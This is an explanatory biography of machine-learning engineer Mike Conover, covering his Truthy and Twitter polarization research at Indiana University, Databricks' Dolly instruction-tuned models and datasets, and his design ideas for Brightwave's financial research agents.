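# Mike Conover's career: from Twitter research at Indiana University to Databricks' Dolly and Brightwave

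## What did Mike Conover do before Databricks?

Mike Conover is an American machine-learning engineer who began by researching political talk on Twitter. He was publishing on the subject at Indiana University by November 2010 and finished his doctorate there in February 2013. He then worked at LinkedIn, and by March 2018 he was an engineer at SkipFlag, a start-up that the business-software company Workday bought that year. He worked at Workday before joining the data company Databricks, where he led the work on its 2023 language model, Dolly. He later co-founded Brightwave, which builds AI research tools for investors.

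Conover's later career involved language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and so can write and answer questions. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, whether or not its makers publish the training data and code. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service.

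### Truthy and the dissertation

At Indiana, Conover worked with faculty mentors Filippo Menczer and Alessandro Flammini, who sat on his doctoral committee and co-wrote his main papers. Their group built Truthy, a system for spotting organised deception on Twitter. R&D World announced the public website on 28 September 2010, five weeks before the US midterm elections, in *Truthy.indiana.edu to search, identify smear tactics, Twitter-bombs through election runup* (2010). Conover was second author of a technical paper that followed in November, *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2010). "Astroturf" here means a campaign that a few people run through many accounts to imitate spontaneous public opinion.

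Conover's dissertation, *Digital Democracy* (2013), gives the fullest account of the system. In it, he retells a case that the researchers Mustafaraj and Metaxas had documented. Nine fake accounts sent 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to a website that smeared a candidate in a Massachusetts special election. Enough real users shared the link that it reached the top of Google's results for the candidate's name.

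Truthy looked for early signs of such a campaign. It filtered live tweets using about 2,500 election keywords and followed each hashtag, username, link or repeated phrase that was spreading fast enough. For each of these "memes", it drew a network of who had passed the message to whom. A classifier then sorted the memes using 31 measurements, most describing the network's shape and few describing the tweets' content. Genuine news stories tended to start in many places and provoke conversation, whereas faked ones often came from unconnected accounts posting the same text.

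The group tested the classifier on 366 hand-labelled memes, 61 of them deceptive. It was 92.6% accurate, compared with 83% for calling every meme legitimate, but it missed 16 of the deceptive memes, about a quarter. Its best accuracy, 96.4%, came after the group rebalanced the data. The rebalanced set held 171 deceptive examples, so some must have been repeats, and copies of one meme may have been in both the training and test portions, which could have inflated the score. The results show only that the method was promising on a small sample.

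Truthy later drew political criticism. About four years after its launch, the Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research responded to several Fox News broadcasts in *The Truth about Truthy*, saying the project was federally funded basic research into how information spreads. Good Authority, a political-science site, interviewed Menczer and Flammini and dismissed claims of Orwellian surveillance.

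Truthy's network diagrams proved useful for Conover's own career. In them, the researchers kept seeing political hashtags split into two clumps of users, who retweeted people in their own clump but mentioned people in the other. Conover says this observation directly prompted his study of polarization. That study and its sequel make up much of two of the four research chapters in his dissertation. The other two cover Truthy and the Occupy Wall Street protests. In the Occupy chapter, he found that New York, California and Washington, D.C. accounted for 58% of the main flow of Occupy messages between states, compared with 28% for ordinary political talk.

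### Who retweets whom, and who answers whom

Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011), in *Political Polarization on Twitter*, began with about 355 million tweets from a sample that Twitter supplied to researchers, covering 14 September to 1 November 2010. To find the political ones they started from the leading hashtag on each side, #tcot on the right (short for "Top Conservatives on Twitter") and #p2 on the left ("Progressives 2.0"), and looked for other tags that appeared alongside them. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient:

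σ(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

S is the set of tweets with the seed hashtag, and T is the set with the other hashtag. The threshold was 0.005, so out of every thousand tweets with either hashtag, at least five had to carry both. This gave 66 hashtags. The authors dropped eleven as too broad or ambiguous, such as #economy and #news, and kept 252,300 tweets from more than 45,000 users.

They built two networks from these tweets. In the retweet network, a link runs from the user who posted a message to a user who retweeted it. In the mention network, a link runs from a user to someone that user named or replied to. The analysis covers the one large connected part of each network, which had 18,470 users for retweets and 7,175 for mentions.

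The researchers then used an algorithm called label propagation to divide each network in two, based only on the links. Every user starts with a label and repeatedly adopts the most common label among their neighbours, until the labels stop changing. The result can depend on the starting labels, so the researchers took those from a second clustering method and ran the procedure a hundred times, with closely matching results.

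Any network can be divided in two, so Conover and his coauthors tested whether the divisions were meaningful. They used modularity, which measures how much more often links fall within groups than chance would produce. It was 0.48 for retweets and 0.17 for mentions. Because the networks differ in size, they then shuffled each one a thousand times, keeping every user's number of links, and divided the shuffled versions in the same way. The real retweet network's modularity was 11 standard deviations above that of its shuffled versions, compared with only 2 for the mention network. A cautious bound in the appendix puts the probability of such a good split arising by chance at no more than 0.8% for retweets and 24% for mentions, so it can't rule out chance for mentions.

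Up to this point nobody had looked at the users' politics. One author read the tweets of 1,000 random users who appeared in both networks and marked each user as left, right or undecidable. An outside judge did the same for 200 of them. Agreement was high for left and right (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.80 and 0.82) and much weaker for undecidable (0.42). A second author then labelled all 1,000, which left only 8% without an assigned political identity.

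The labels matched the retweet clusters well. One cluster, with 7,115 users, was 93% right-leaning, and the other, with 11,355, was 80% left-leaning. By contrast, nearly everyone in the mention network belonged to a single cluster that was 52% right-leaning and 40% left-leaning. Setting the algorithm to find more clusters produced smaller mixed groups.

To put numbers on the contact between the sides, the authors compared the links they observed with the links they would expect if people ignored politics. For links from right to left the expected number is

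E[R → L] = k_R × U_L / (U_L + U_R)

where k_R is the number of links that start from right-leaning users, and U_L and U_R are the numbers of left- and right-leaning users. A ratio of 1 means that politics made no difference.

| Direction of link | Retweets, observed ÷ expected | Mentions, observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 1.70 | 1.23 |
| Left to right | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Right to left | 0.03 | 0.77 |
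| Right to right | 2.32 | 1.31 |

The ratios only balance if about 58% of the labelled users leaned left. If users ignored politics, about 58 of every 100 links from right-leaning users would therefore go to left-leaning users. For mentions the ratio is 0.77, so about 45 of every 100 links (0.77 × 58) went to the left. For retweets the ratio is 0.03, so fewer than 2 in 100 did. A retweet link runs from the author to the person who passes the message on, so left-leaning users almost never retweeted what right-leaning users wrote.

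Conover and his coauthors hypothesized that "content injection" explains why people talked to opponents so often but rarely retweeted them. A partisan adds the other side's hashtag to a message, which then appears in a stream that opponents read. They won't retweet it, but some will answer, and an answer counts as a mention. Nearly 30% of the tweets in the #p2 stream came from right-leaning users, and some progressives had set up a new tag, #p21, to get away from them.

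For a statistical test, the authors gave each hashtag a "valence" between −1 (only the left uses it) and +1 (only the right does), after correcting for how much each side tweets. On this scale, #p2 scores about −0.6 and #tcot about +0.4. Users whose hashtags averaged near the middle sent a larger share of their mentions to the other side, and received a larger share from it, than users with one-sided hashtags. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but so does a simpler explanation, that people who already like arguing with the other side pick up its hashtags along the way. The data record which hashtags people used and whom they answered, but not their motives.

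Conover and his co-authors described much of the content in the mixed mention network as disparaging and warned that such contact might harden existing views. The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing when the paper appeared, thought the result could be read hopefully or gloomily, and noted that the authors leaned towards the gloomy reading.

### The more active side

In the sequel, *Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity*, Conover, Gonçalves and colleagues (2012) examined how the two camps differed. They inferred the politics of the 18,470 users in the retweet network from their clusters, which was right about 87% of the time. They then gathered all the sampled tweets, political or not, from 17,488 of these users over the eighteen weeks from September 2010 to early January 2011.

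| Measure | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Users with activity data | 10,741 | 6,747 |
| Tweets with a political hashtag | 12% | 22% |
| Profiles that state a political alignment | 24.6% | 38.7% |
| Political tweets with a web link | 50.8% | 62.5% |
| Average follow links per user, within own side | 81 | 234 |
| Connected pairs who follow each other | 42.8% | 64.8% |
| Average retweet links per user, within own side | 2.9 | 5.6 |

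On nearly every measure the right was more active and more closely connected, and the authors argued that its messages could therefore spread faster and further. They contrasted this with surveys from 2008, in which Obama's voters were more active online. The comparison is loose because the surveys covered voters, while the newer data covered people who used hashtags.

Conover and colleagues report that right-leaning users produced 54% more political content in total than left-leaning users, despite being fewer. Their other figures imply a lead of about 5% in total, or 68% per user. Political content made up 22% of the right's 1,390,528 tweets, or about 306,000, and 12% of the left's 2,420,370, or about 290,000. The size of the gap depends on which figures are correct.

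### What the samples can support

Everyone in these two studies had used a political hashtag in an election season. In *Network structure and patterns of information diversity on Twitter*, Shore, Baek and Dellarocas (2016) argue that the 2011 paper and several others sampled people prone to political division, and so reveal little about social media in general. They used a nearly complete record of tweets linking to news stories over 300 hours, from 215,174 users. They scored the political slant of each news source and compared what an account posted with what it received from the accounts it followed. On average, an account's posts were only about 0.7 times as slanted as its feed. Posts were more extreme than the feed only in a small core of very active, widely followed accounts, which were responsible for most of the tweets that people received.

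Given this objection, Conover's 2011 paper can't be used to estimate what share of Twitter users lived in a partisan bubble, nor his 2012 paper to conclude that conservative voters in general had become more engaged. Conover and his co-authors checked their hashtags against a broader set of election tweets and called the coverage representative, but the hashtags caught only 26.4% of that set. The contrast between retweets and mentions is less affected by the objection. The hand-labelled users all appeared in both networks, so the same kind of people, chosen in the same way, were behaving differently in the two.

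Later work on broader samples also finds plenty of contact between people with opposing politics. In *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter*, Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) took a random 1% sample of tweets from 2020, on any topic, and inferred users' politics from the accounts they followed. About a third of replies crossed party lines, and the share was nearly the same for Democrats and Republicans. These replies also tended to be more toxic.

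Menczer has returned to the question. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in _F*** You Biden_, used a language model to label posts and replies on X (formerly Twitter) from the 2024 presidential campaign. Accounts labelled Republican wrote 66% of the replies to Democratic posts, while accounts labelled Democratic wrote 29% of the replies to Republican posts. In both directions, replies to the other party were slightly more toxic than replies within a party. These results fit the gloomy reading from 2011 fairly well.

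Retweets also still show the same pattern. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500 million tweets from the 2020 election in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* and found that people who retweeted a wider range of political material were more polarized. This is a correlation, but it challenges the expectation that a more varied media diet makes people more moderate.

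Whether these findings show "echo chambers" depends a good deal on how one measures them. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies and found that 76 supported the idea, 27 had mixed results and 26 gave it little or no support. Studies of who connects with whom usually found echo chambers, while surveys and studies of everything a person reads and watches usually did not. Conover's retweet network is evidence of the first kind, since it shows whom people were willing to amplify, which is narrower than what they had seen. Bruns (2026) goes further in *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation*, arguing that worries about isolation address the wrong problem. The 2011 mention network gives him some support, because its two camps constantly replied to each other.

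### LinkedIn, SkipFlag and Workday

Fewer sources cover Conover's career after he left the university, and most of them are speaker biographies. O'Reilly's *Mike Conover*, written for a data conference in March 2018, credits him with leading news relevance research and development at LinkedIn, which meant choosing which news to show each member. An undated page, iPressLive's *Conover Michael*, calls him a "staff data scientist" at LinkedIn in its heading and a "senior data scientist" in its text. Neither biography gives dates for his time at the company.

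Brightwave, his present company, claims in *From Complex Systems to Smarter Investment Decisions* (2025) that his team at LinkedIn used 500 million job transitions to forecast market movements. This is plausible, since job moves might reveal which firms are growing before their accounts show it. But the claim rests on the company's word, as Brightwave names no paper and gives no dates, method or measure of how good the forecasts were.

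SkipFlag's software built a knowledge base from a company's existing conversations, support tickets and other messages and kept it up to date, according to AI by the Bay's *Peter Skomoroch*. It could answer employees' questions about the people, topics and facts inside the firm. Peter Skomoroch was a co-founder and the chief executive. He worked at LinkedIn from 2009 to 2014, ending as head of data products, and then spent eight months at the investment firm Accel, according to Wellfound's *Peter Skomoroch*. TWIML AI's *Peter Skomoroch* also lists him as a co-founder and dates Workday's purchase of SkipFlag to 2018. None of the three profiles includes the other founders' names or the purchase price.

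An O'Reilly biography from March 2018 lists Conover as a "machine intelligence engineer" at SkipFlag and does not call him a founder. It is unclear when he joined.

He then worked for Workday itself. AI Council's *Mike Conover*, also undated, gives his title there as principal data scientist, above a biography that still describes him as a SkipFlag engineer. A later profile, Silicon Flatirons' *Mike Conover*, confirms that he worked at Workday but gives no title or dates. Neither page supports the more senior title of director of financials machine learning or describes what he built there.

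## How was Dolly built, and what did it show?

Databricks sells software for storing and analysing companies' data. Conover led its work on Dolly, which the company released in two versions, in March and April 2023. His title was staff software engineer, according to Bitlauncher's *Latent Space Podcast 4/28/23 [Summary]*, which outlines an interview with him.

*Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) announced the first version of Dolly on 24 March. Nine people signed the announcement: Conover, Matt Hayes, Ankit Mathur, Xiangrui Meng, Jianwei Xie, Jun Wan, Patrick Wendell, Matei Zaharia and the chief executive, Ali Ghodsi. The credits for Dolly 2.0 drop Meng and add Sam Shah and Reynold Xin. Conover's name comes first in both lists, but neither shows who did which part.

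### Instruction tuning

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. If it is given a question, it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. In instruction tuning, engineers collect pairs of requests and good responses, then adjust the model's parameters to make each response slightly more likely to follow its request. After training on thousands of pairs, the model tends to respond sensibly to new requests too.

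OpenAI had used this method on InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT, with about 13,000 examples and 40 labellers. Databricks cited both figures in its Dolly 2.0 announcement, which Qiita's *Free Dolly* (2023) reproduces in Japanese.

### Dolly 1.0 and the $30 figure

Conover and his colleagues built the first Dolly from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that the open research group EleutherAI had released in June 2021. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they compared it with, has 175 billion. They trained Dolly on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses from Alpaca, a Stanford project released earlier in the same month as Dolly. The Stanford team had used the pairs to tune LLaMA, a newer model whose weights Meta had released to academic researchers. Using them on GPT-J showed how much the same training could improve a much older model. Dolly was named after the sheep that was the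 first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

Databricks said one pass through the data took 30 minutes on a single machine with eight A100 graphics processors. On launch day, Ghodsi spoke of "30 bucks, one server and three hours", according to VentureBeat's *Databricks debuts ChatGPT-like Dolly, a clone any enterprise can own* (2023). Several passes through the data might explain the longer time. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks open-sources an AI it says is as good as ChatGPT* (2023) reported a higher price, quoting the company as saying anybody could do it "for a hundred dollars". By April, Databricks gave the price as less than $30, in the announcement that Stephen's Lighthouse's *Free Dolly* reposted.

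These sums are small because they cover only the last step. EleutherAI had already done the expensive training of GPT-J, and Stanford's team had already made the examples. Conover and his co-authors put the training of each LLaMA model at more than 80,000 processor-hours, while Dolly's half hour on eight processors comes to four processor-hours. *Dolly Replication* successfully repeated the last step in six hours on a workstation with two graphics processors.

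The announcement compares answers from the untuned GPT-J with Dolly's. Asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, GPT-J produced some biography and then what looks like a conversation between two named speakers, one of whom advises against writing love letters to the dead. Dolly produced a recognisable letter, with a greeting, three short paragraphs and a blank for the sender's name, although the contents are odd (on first seeing Poe, the sender "never wanted to see you again"). Conover and colleagues told readers to notice the change from GPT-J's answer to a recognisable letter, not the quality of the writing.

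Customers most often asked whether they could use Dolly commercially, and Databricks answered "probably not" because of the Alpaca data. Stanford's team had generated that data with an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". The data also had a non-commercial licence. Databricks restricted Dolly to research in an early version of the code's documentation, although SiliconANGLE had reported that anyone could use it for any purpose.

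On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Hello Dolly* (2023) that the reuse of Alpaca's data was a shame, and predicted that someone would soon make a freely licensed replacement. Databricks did so itself 19 days later.

### Dolly 2.0 and its 15,000 examples

Databricks released Dolly 2.0 on 12 April 2023. It replaced GPT-J with the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a newer EleutherAI model, and the Alpaca data with examples written by Databricks employees. The company also offered versions with 6.9 and 2.8 billion parameters.

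The organisers aimed for 13,000 examples, to match InstructGPT, but at first doubted they would reach even 10,000. They set up a contest with prizes for the top 20 contributors and a leaderboard that changed every night, and had more than 15,000 examples within a week. Databricks told contributors not to use generative AI or take material from the web, except Wikipedia passages for certain tasks. Halfway through, it let them answer one another's questions.

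Databricks credited more than 5,000 employees with writing the examples. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) put the entire workforce at 5,000, so nearly everyone would have had to take part, writing an average of about three examples each. The dataset's description refers to "thousands" of employees, which is more plausible.

The examples fall into eight types. The requests in the table come from the dataset.

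| Type | What the employee supplied | Sample request |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | A question for general knowledge or a quick search, and an answer | Why can camels survive for long without water? |
| Closed question | A question, a Wikipedia passage and an answer based on it | When did Virgin Australia start operating? |
| Information extraction | Particular facts from a Wikipedia passage | Extract all of the dates mentioned in this paragraph |
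| Summary | A shorter version of a Wikipedia passage | Please summarize what Linkedin does. |
| Brainstorming | A list of ideas | Give me some ideas to manage my manager. |
| Classification | Items sorted into groups | Which is a species of fish? Tope or Rope |
| Creative writing | A story, scene or other free composition | write a scene between two actors discussing movie Inception |
| Free-form | Anything else | How do I start running? |

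Each record has four fields. This is the one about Virgin Australia, with the longer texts in summary:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | When did Virgin Australia start operating? |
| Context | A Wikipedia passage on the airline, including its size, its original name and its first day of service |
| Response | On 31 August 2000, as Virgin Blue, with two aircraft on one route |
| Category | Closed question |

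The employee's response repeats part of the passage nearly word for word. Training on records like this one makes a model more likely to answer from the text it has been given, which is useful to a company that wants to ask questions about its own documents. The record adds little to the model's knowledge of airlines.

Databricks allowed commercial use of every part of Dolly 2.0. The weights have an MIT licence. The software catalogue Ecosyste.ms lists the code under an Apache 2.0 licence. The data have a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 3.0, which requires users to credit the source and share any adapted version on the same terms. OSAI Index's *Dolly* also links to public copies of Pythia's weights and original training data, so outsiders could examine the base model as well as Databricks' additions.

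Databricks argued that examples written by professionals would be better than machine-made ones, which often contain invented facts. "We looked over all the answers," Ghodsi said in VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use*. Some bad answers still got through. In one record, William I of the Netherlands is named as the man who became king of Holland in 1806, but that was Napoleon's brother Louis. In another, the question is how to contribute to Spark, an open-source program, and the response is only that anyone can. Databricks later removed records in which the response merely repeated the instruction.

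Ghodsi acknowledged to Tech Brew that the authors were mostly men at a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians" among them. He hoped that other users would add their own examples.

### How close was it to ChatGPT?

SiliconANGLE quoted Databricks as calling Dolly 1.0 "as magical as ChatGPT", but that phrase does not appear in the announcement on the company's website. The announcement makes the milder claim that Dolly showed "a surprising degree" of ChatGPT's ability to follow instructions.

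The announcement supports this with answers to five requests. GPT-J's answers before and after the tuning clearly differ, which is good evidence that the tuning changed its behaviour. The examples are poor evidence of how Dolly compares with ChatGPT, because Databricks chose them, gave no count of failures and did not print ChatGPT's answers to the same requests.

Even these showcase answers contain mistakes. When the team asked for five science fiction books, Dolly 1.0 listed *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice and included *The Lord of the Rings*, which is fantasy. The Dolly 2.0 announcement includes a subtler mistake in an answer about Databricks' own documentation on "warehouses", the computing services that run database queries. According to the documentation, a user who creates a warehouse through the programming interface must explicitly request the "serverless" type. Dolly's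 answer is fluent and has the right form, but it names the "pro" type instead, so it is wrong on the point that matters to the user.

In May 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues examined this gap between style and ability in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using varying amounts of its output. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks rare in their training examples. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and human raters could easily miss the difference.

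Dolly 1.0 was a similar model, a small one tuned on a larger model's output, so its polished answers are little evidence of factual knowledge. Dolly 2.0 was tuned on text written by people, so it was not an imitation model in this sense. But its 15,000 examples were still a small source of facts compared with the text used to pretrain a base model.

Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* includes scores on seven standard tests of science knowledge, common sense and reading, in which a model picks from a set of possible answers. It combines the scores, s₁ to s₇, into a geometric mean:

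g = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7)

A very low score on one test pulls this mean down further than it would an ordinary average.

| Base model | Mean before tuning | Model after tuning | Mean after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.566 | Dolly 1.0 | 0.583 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.523 | Dolly 2.0, smallest | 0.545 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.544 | Dolly 2.0, middle | 0.573 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.560 | Dolly 2.0, largest | 0.568 |
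| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 0.602 | none | none |

Tuning raised every mean by 0.008 to 0.030. GPT-NeoX, a larger EleutherAI model without any instruction tuning, still beat all four Dolly models, so on these seven tests a larger base model helped more than instruction tuning did. Conover and his co-authors had instead suggested that much of the improvement in models like ChatGPT might come from instruction data "rather than larger or better-tuned base models". But the tests don't measure how well a model follows instructions, and the table has no score for ChatGPT, so the results don't show how close Dolly came to it.

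The largest Dolly 2.0 also scored lower than Dolly 1.0, which had half as many parameters. Nearly all of the difference comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Tuning cut the 12-billion-parameter model's BoolQ score from 0.67 to 0.57, whereas Dolly 1.0 scored 0.69. Without BoolQ, both models have a mean score of 0.568. Databricks suspected the size and composition of the tuning data but wanted further study. The data can't fully explain the drop, because tuning on the same examples slightly raised the middle-sized model's BoolQ score, from 0.63 to 0.64.

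Databricks stated in bold type that Dolly 2.0 was not state of the art. It said the model struggled with complicated prompts, programming, arithmetic, facts, dates, open-ended questions, lists of a set length and humour, among other things. The model had also lost some of Pythia's abilities during tuning, such as laying out a letter properly.

Offensive output was another risk, because the base model had been trained on web text that nobody had filtered for offensive content. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, warned in Tech Brew that responses could be "rude, short, toxic, and offensive to some". He thought Dolly was a good first step for companies with machine-learning experience but "a very dangerous experiment" for beginners. Ghodsi was less worried, saying his customers had narrow business uses in mind and would not be offering a chatbot to the public.

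### Was Dolly 2.0 the first of its kind?

Databricks made this claim more strongly in some places than in others. The title of its announcement called Dolly 2.0 the "World's First Truly Open Instruction-Tuned LLM" (large language model), and Bajza and Lee repeated the phrase on the company's website later that year in *Congratulations to Summer Hackathon Winners!*. Qiita's translation preserves another version of the title, with "First Open and Commercially Viable" in place of "First Truly Open". The announcement's opening paragraph claims more narrowly that Dolly 2.0 is the first open-source model to follow instructions after tuning on human-written examples that anyone may use for research or business.

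Alpaca, another cheap instruction-tuned model, came out a few weeks earlier, but it does not contradict any of these claims because its base model was restricted to researchers and its training data could not be used commercially. Databricks gave the same reason for setting aside three other models, Koala, GPT4All and Vicuna.

Databricks left OpenChatKit off that list. The start-up Together had released it on 10 March 2023, a month before Dolly 2.0. It included a 20-billion-parameter chat model that Together had tuned on an open set of instructions and released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Ghodsi therefore went too far when he told SiliconANGLE that Dolly 2.0 permitted commercial use "unlike previous models". He was more careful with VentureBeat, granting that businesses could already use other language models but adding, "They won't talk to you like Dolly 2.0."

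The narrow claim is easier to support. OpenChatKit's instructions came largely from existing material that its makers had reformatted, whereas Databricks' employees wrote theirs for the purpose. Willison, in *Free Dolly*, also wrote that the human-written data distinguished the model from its recent rivals, and he found Dolly 2.0 much more interesting than its predecessor. Conover's later wording, "one of the first", is easier to defend than the title.

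### What became of the model and the data

Databricks stopped developing Dolly fairly soon. The last code change in Ecosyste.ms's record dates from 30 June 2023, and in 2024 the company released DBRX, a far larger model with 132 billion parameters. In October 2025, Hugging Face's *Databricks*, the company's page on the model-sharing site, still offered all four Dolly models. By June 2026, Hugging Face no longer listed any public models from Databricks, including DBRX, and it is unclear why. Microsoft's *Databricks*, a page in that company's model catalogue, still included the largest Dolly 2.0 model in May 2026.

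The dataset has lasted better than the models. It was still on Hugging Face in June 2026, with 31,400 downloads listed, compared with about 22,600 for the four Dolly models combined the previous October. Download counts don't show what people did with the data, but other developers have built on it. Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, produced a corrected version and translated it into other languages. In December 2025 the training library Oumi included code for loading Argilla's English version. AIKosh, the Indian government's AI portal, updated its listing of the dataset in August 2026 and recommended it as free of the restrictions that come with model-written data, though the portal listed only three downloads.

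## What did Conover build at Brightwave, and who runs it now?

Conover founded Brightwave with Brandon Kotara in 2023, a few months after Dolly's release. Brightwave's main product reads large collections of financial documents and writes research from them. Conover was chief executive in August 2025. A year later Kotara had the job, and the company was moving towards a different kind of product.

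Both founders had worked at Workday. Brightwave's company page, *Transforming how decisions are made*, lists Kotara as a former technical lead for the AI in Workday's personnel software and Conover as a former director of financials machine learning. Kotara had also been chief technology officer of LedgerX, a federally regulated derivatives exchange and clearinghouse. In October 2024 Brightwave said it was 16 months old, which puts its founding at around June 2023. The product followed in early 2024, according to *Brightwave, AI-Powered Research Startup, Announces $15M Series A Funding* (Janowski, 2024).

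### The problem and the money

Conover told Clint Betts in *Mike Conover Transcript* (2024) that a fund manager's job is to know something about the market that nobody else has noticed. The clues may be in company filings, earnings calls, news, podcasts or the Congressional Record, which together contain more than anyone can keep in mind. Conover traced his interest in the problem to his earlier jobs, where data from Twitter, LinkedIn and Workday had shown him the structure of systems too large for any one person to see. His work on language models then convinced him that software would soon be able to read large amounts of text.

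He gave more concrete examples in a 2025 conference talk. A team bidding for a company gets access to a "data room", the seller's collection of confidential documents, and has to find the serious risks in thousands of pages before rival bidders do. A mutual fund analyst may follow 80 to 120 companies that all report their earnings within the same few weeks. An investor completing a purchase may have to find the early-termination clauses in 800 supplier contracts. Conover said the junior analysts who do much of this work "get put in a meat grinder".

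Brightwave announced $6 million of seed funding in June 2024. Decibel Partners led the round, and the other investors included Point72 Ventures, Moonfire Ventures and individual executives from several technology companies, including Databricks and LinkedIn, where Conover had worked. Decibel also led the next round, which raised $15 million and included OMERS Ventures. SiliconANGLE's *Brightwave raises $15M to accelerate financial research with AI* (2024) reported the second round on 29 October and put Brightwave's total funding at $21 million. Brightwave still gave that total in August 2025.

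Brightwave published two figures about its business, but it is hard to judge the company's size from either. In June 2024 it said its customers managed more than $120 billion. That is all the money those firms manage, not what they paid Brightwave or invested with its help, and one large client can account for much of it (Brightwave mentioned a hedge fund with $20 billion). In October it said revenue had quadrupled in four months. It did not give the starting figure, which may have been small since the product was less than a year old.

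### How Conover thought a research agent should work

In *Trust, but Verify*, his talk at the AI Engineer Summit, Conover (2025) explained what he had learned from building a research agent. A research agent is a language model that plans and carries out the steps of a research task, such as searching and checking documents.

He began with how mistakes accumulate. If someone asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list the organisations in a news article, the list may include some products. If the next step looks up everything on the list as a company, that step starts from a mistake, and nothing in a fluent final report will reveal it. Conover supposed that each step had an error rate of 5% or 10%. The written version of *Trust, but Verify* makes clear that these rates were illustrative.

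Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, that the steps are independent and that one mistake spoils the result. The chance that a job of n steps comes out clean is then

P(no mistakes) = (1 − e)^n

The figures in this table are illustrative too. They follow from the formula and do not measure Brightwave's product or anyone else's.

| Error rate per step | Clean after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
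|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

If each step has a 5% error rate, a ten-step job comes out with no errors only about 60% of the time. A check after each step that fixes four out of five mistakes and never spoils a correct answer would cut the error rate to 1%, and the whole job would then come out clean about 90% of the time. Real jobs don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because some mistakes are harmless, later steps may repair earlier ones, and one badly scanned document can cause errors at several steps. Speaking with Betts, Conover compared the buildup of errors to a machine with eight joints in a row, which is loose even though nobody would notice the small amount of play in any one joint.

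His remedy was to have the software send a new request, after the model draws a finding from a document, asking whether the document supports it. Conover said this worked better than asking for the check within the original answer, because there the model is "primed to be credulous" about what it has just written. He was reporting his company's experience and gave no figures. A separate check also helps only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first attempt, and a model that misreads a clause once may well misread it again.

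Conover also recommended asking several narrow questions instead of using one huge prompt. He had noticed that OpenAI's o1 model usually wrote only 2,000 to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), despite an advertised limit of 100,000. He suspected that instruction tuning was the cause. People find it hard to write 50,000 coherent words, so the example answers are short, and the model learns to write at that length. A single report on thousands of pages therefore leaves out a great deal. When he asked for an analysis of the global financial crisis, the rise of shadow banking got about three sentences. Ten requests on separate themes, at 2,500 tokens each, would give 25,000 tokens. These lengths apply only to models of that period, but answers to narrow questions are also easier to check with any model.

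Splitting up the work can separate a passage from its context. The written version of the talk gives the example of a contract that allows termination on 30 days' notice and an addendum that changes the period to 60. Software that treats these as unrelated passages might report either number, or a contradiction. It needs to record that the addendum amends the contract, and in the example a person still has to confirm that the addendum applies.

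Speed mattered to Conover because it helps people learn to use a research agent, which they do by comparing the report they expected with the one they got. An analyst who did nothing else in an eight-hour day could make that comparison 24 times if each report took 20 minutes, or 60 times if each took eight. He used the term "latency trap" for what happens when developers add more checking in the hope of a better report, and users wait longer and learn more slowly. Speed therefore conflicts with his advice on verification. He suggested choosing a suitable model for each step, which would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

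The analyst should also be able to challenge the report, which Conover described as only one view of everything the software had found. Brightwave's users could open a citation, highlight any passage and ask for more, or look through a list of findings, including some the report had barely mentioned. One such finding might be a factory fire at a company's only supplier of a part. He thought people had to steer the work because they know things that no document contains, such as what a manager said in a meeting.

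Conover expected the best systems eventually to replace this approach with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens the choices that lead to good results. Such systems would learn whole sequences of searches and other actions, so they could take a step that looked unhelpful at first but improved the final answer. He called this an open research problem and advised developers in the meantime to limit what an agent may do. Cerebral Valley's *Brightwave* (2024), an interview from the previous September, had already described the company's method as a "structured approach to agentic AI". Conover did expect products built around one profession's work to last, because they save busy people from becoming experts in writing prompts.

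### The research agents of August 2025

Brightwave announced its own research agents in August 2025 and offered them for work beyond finance. One of its examples was a request for a report on the property and energy companies likely to gain from an executive order on AI.

The software first uses the request to plan what kind of document to produce and the steps to produce it. An agent then carries out the plan in the background. It searches sources such as government websites and company filings, combines the findings and writes the report, using separate tools for reasoning and fact-checking. The user can look at interim results and redirect the agent while it works. A second system, which Brightwave calls an "LLM judge", then compares the finished report with "satisfaction criteria" based on the request. If the report falls short, it goes back for revision before the user receives it, according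 to Brightwave's *Introducing Research Agents*.

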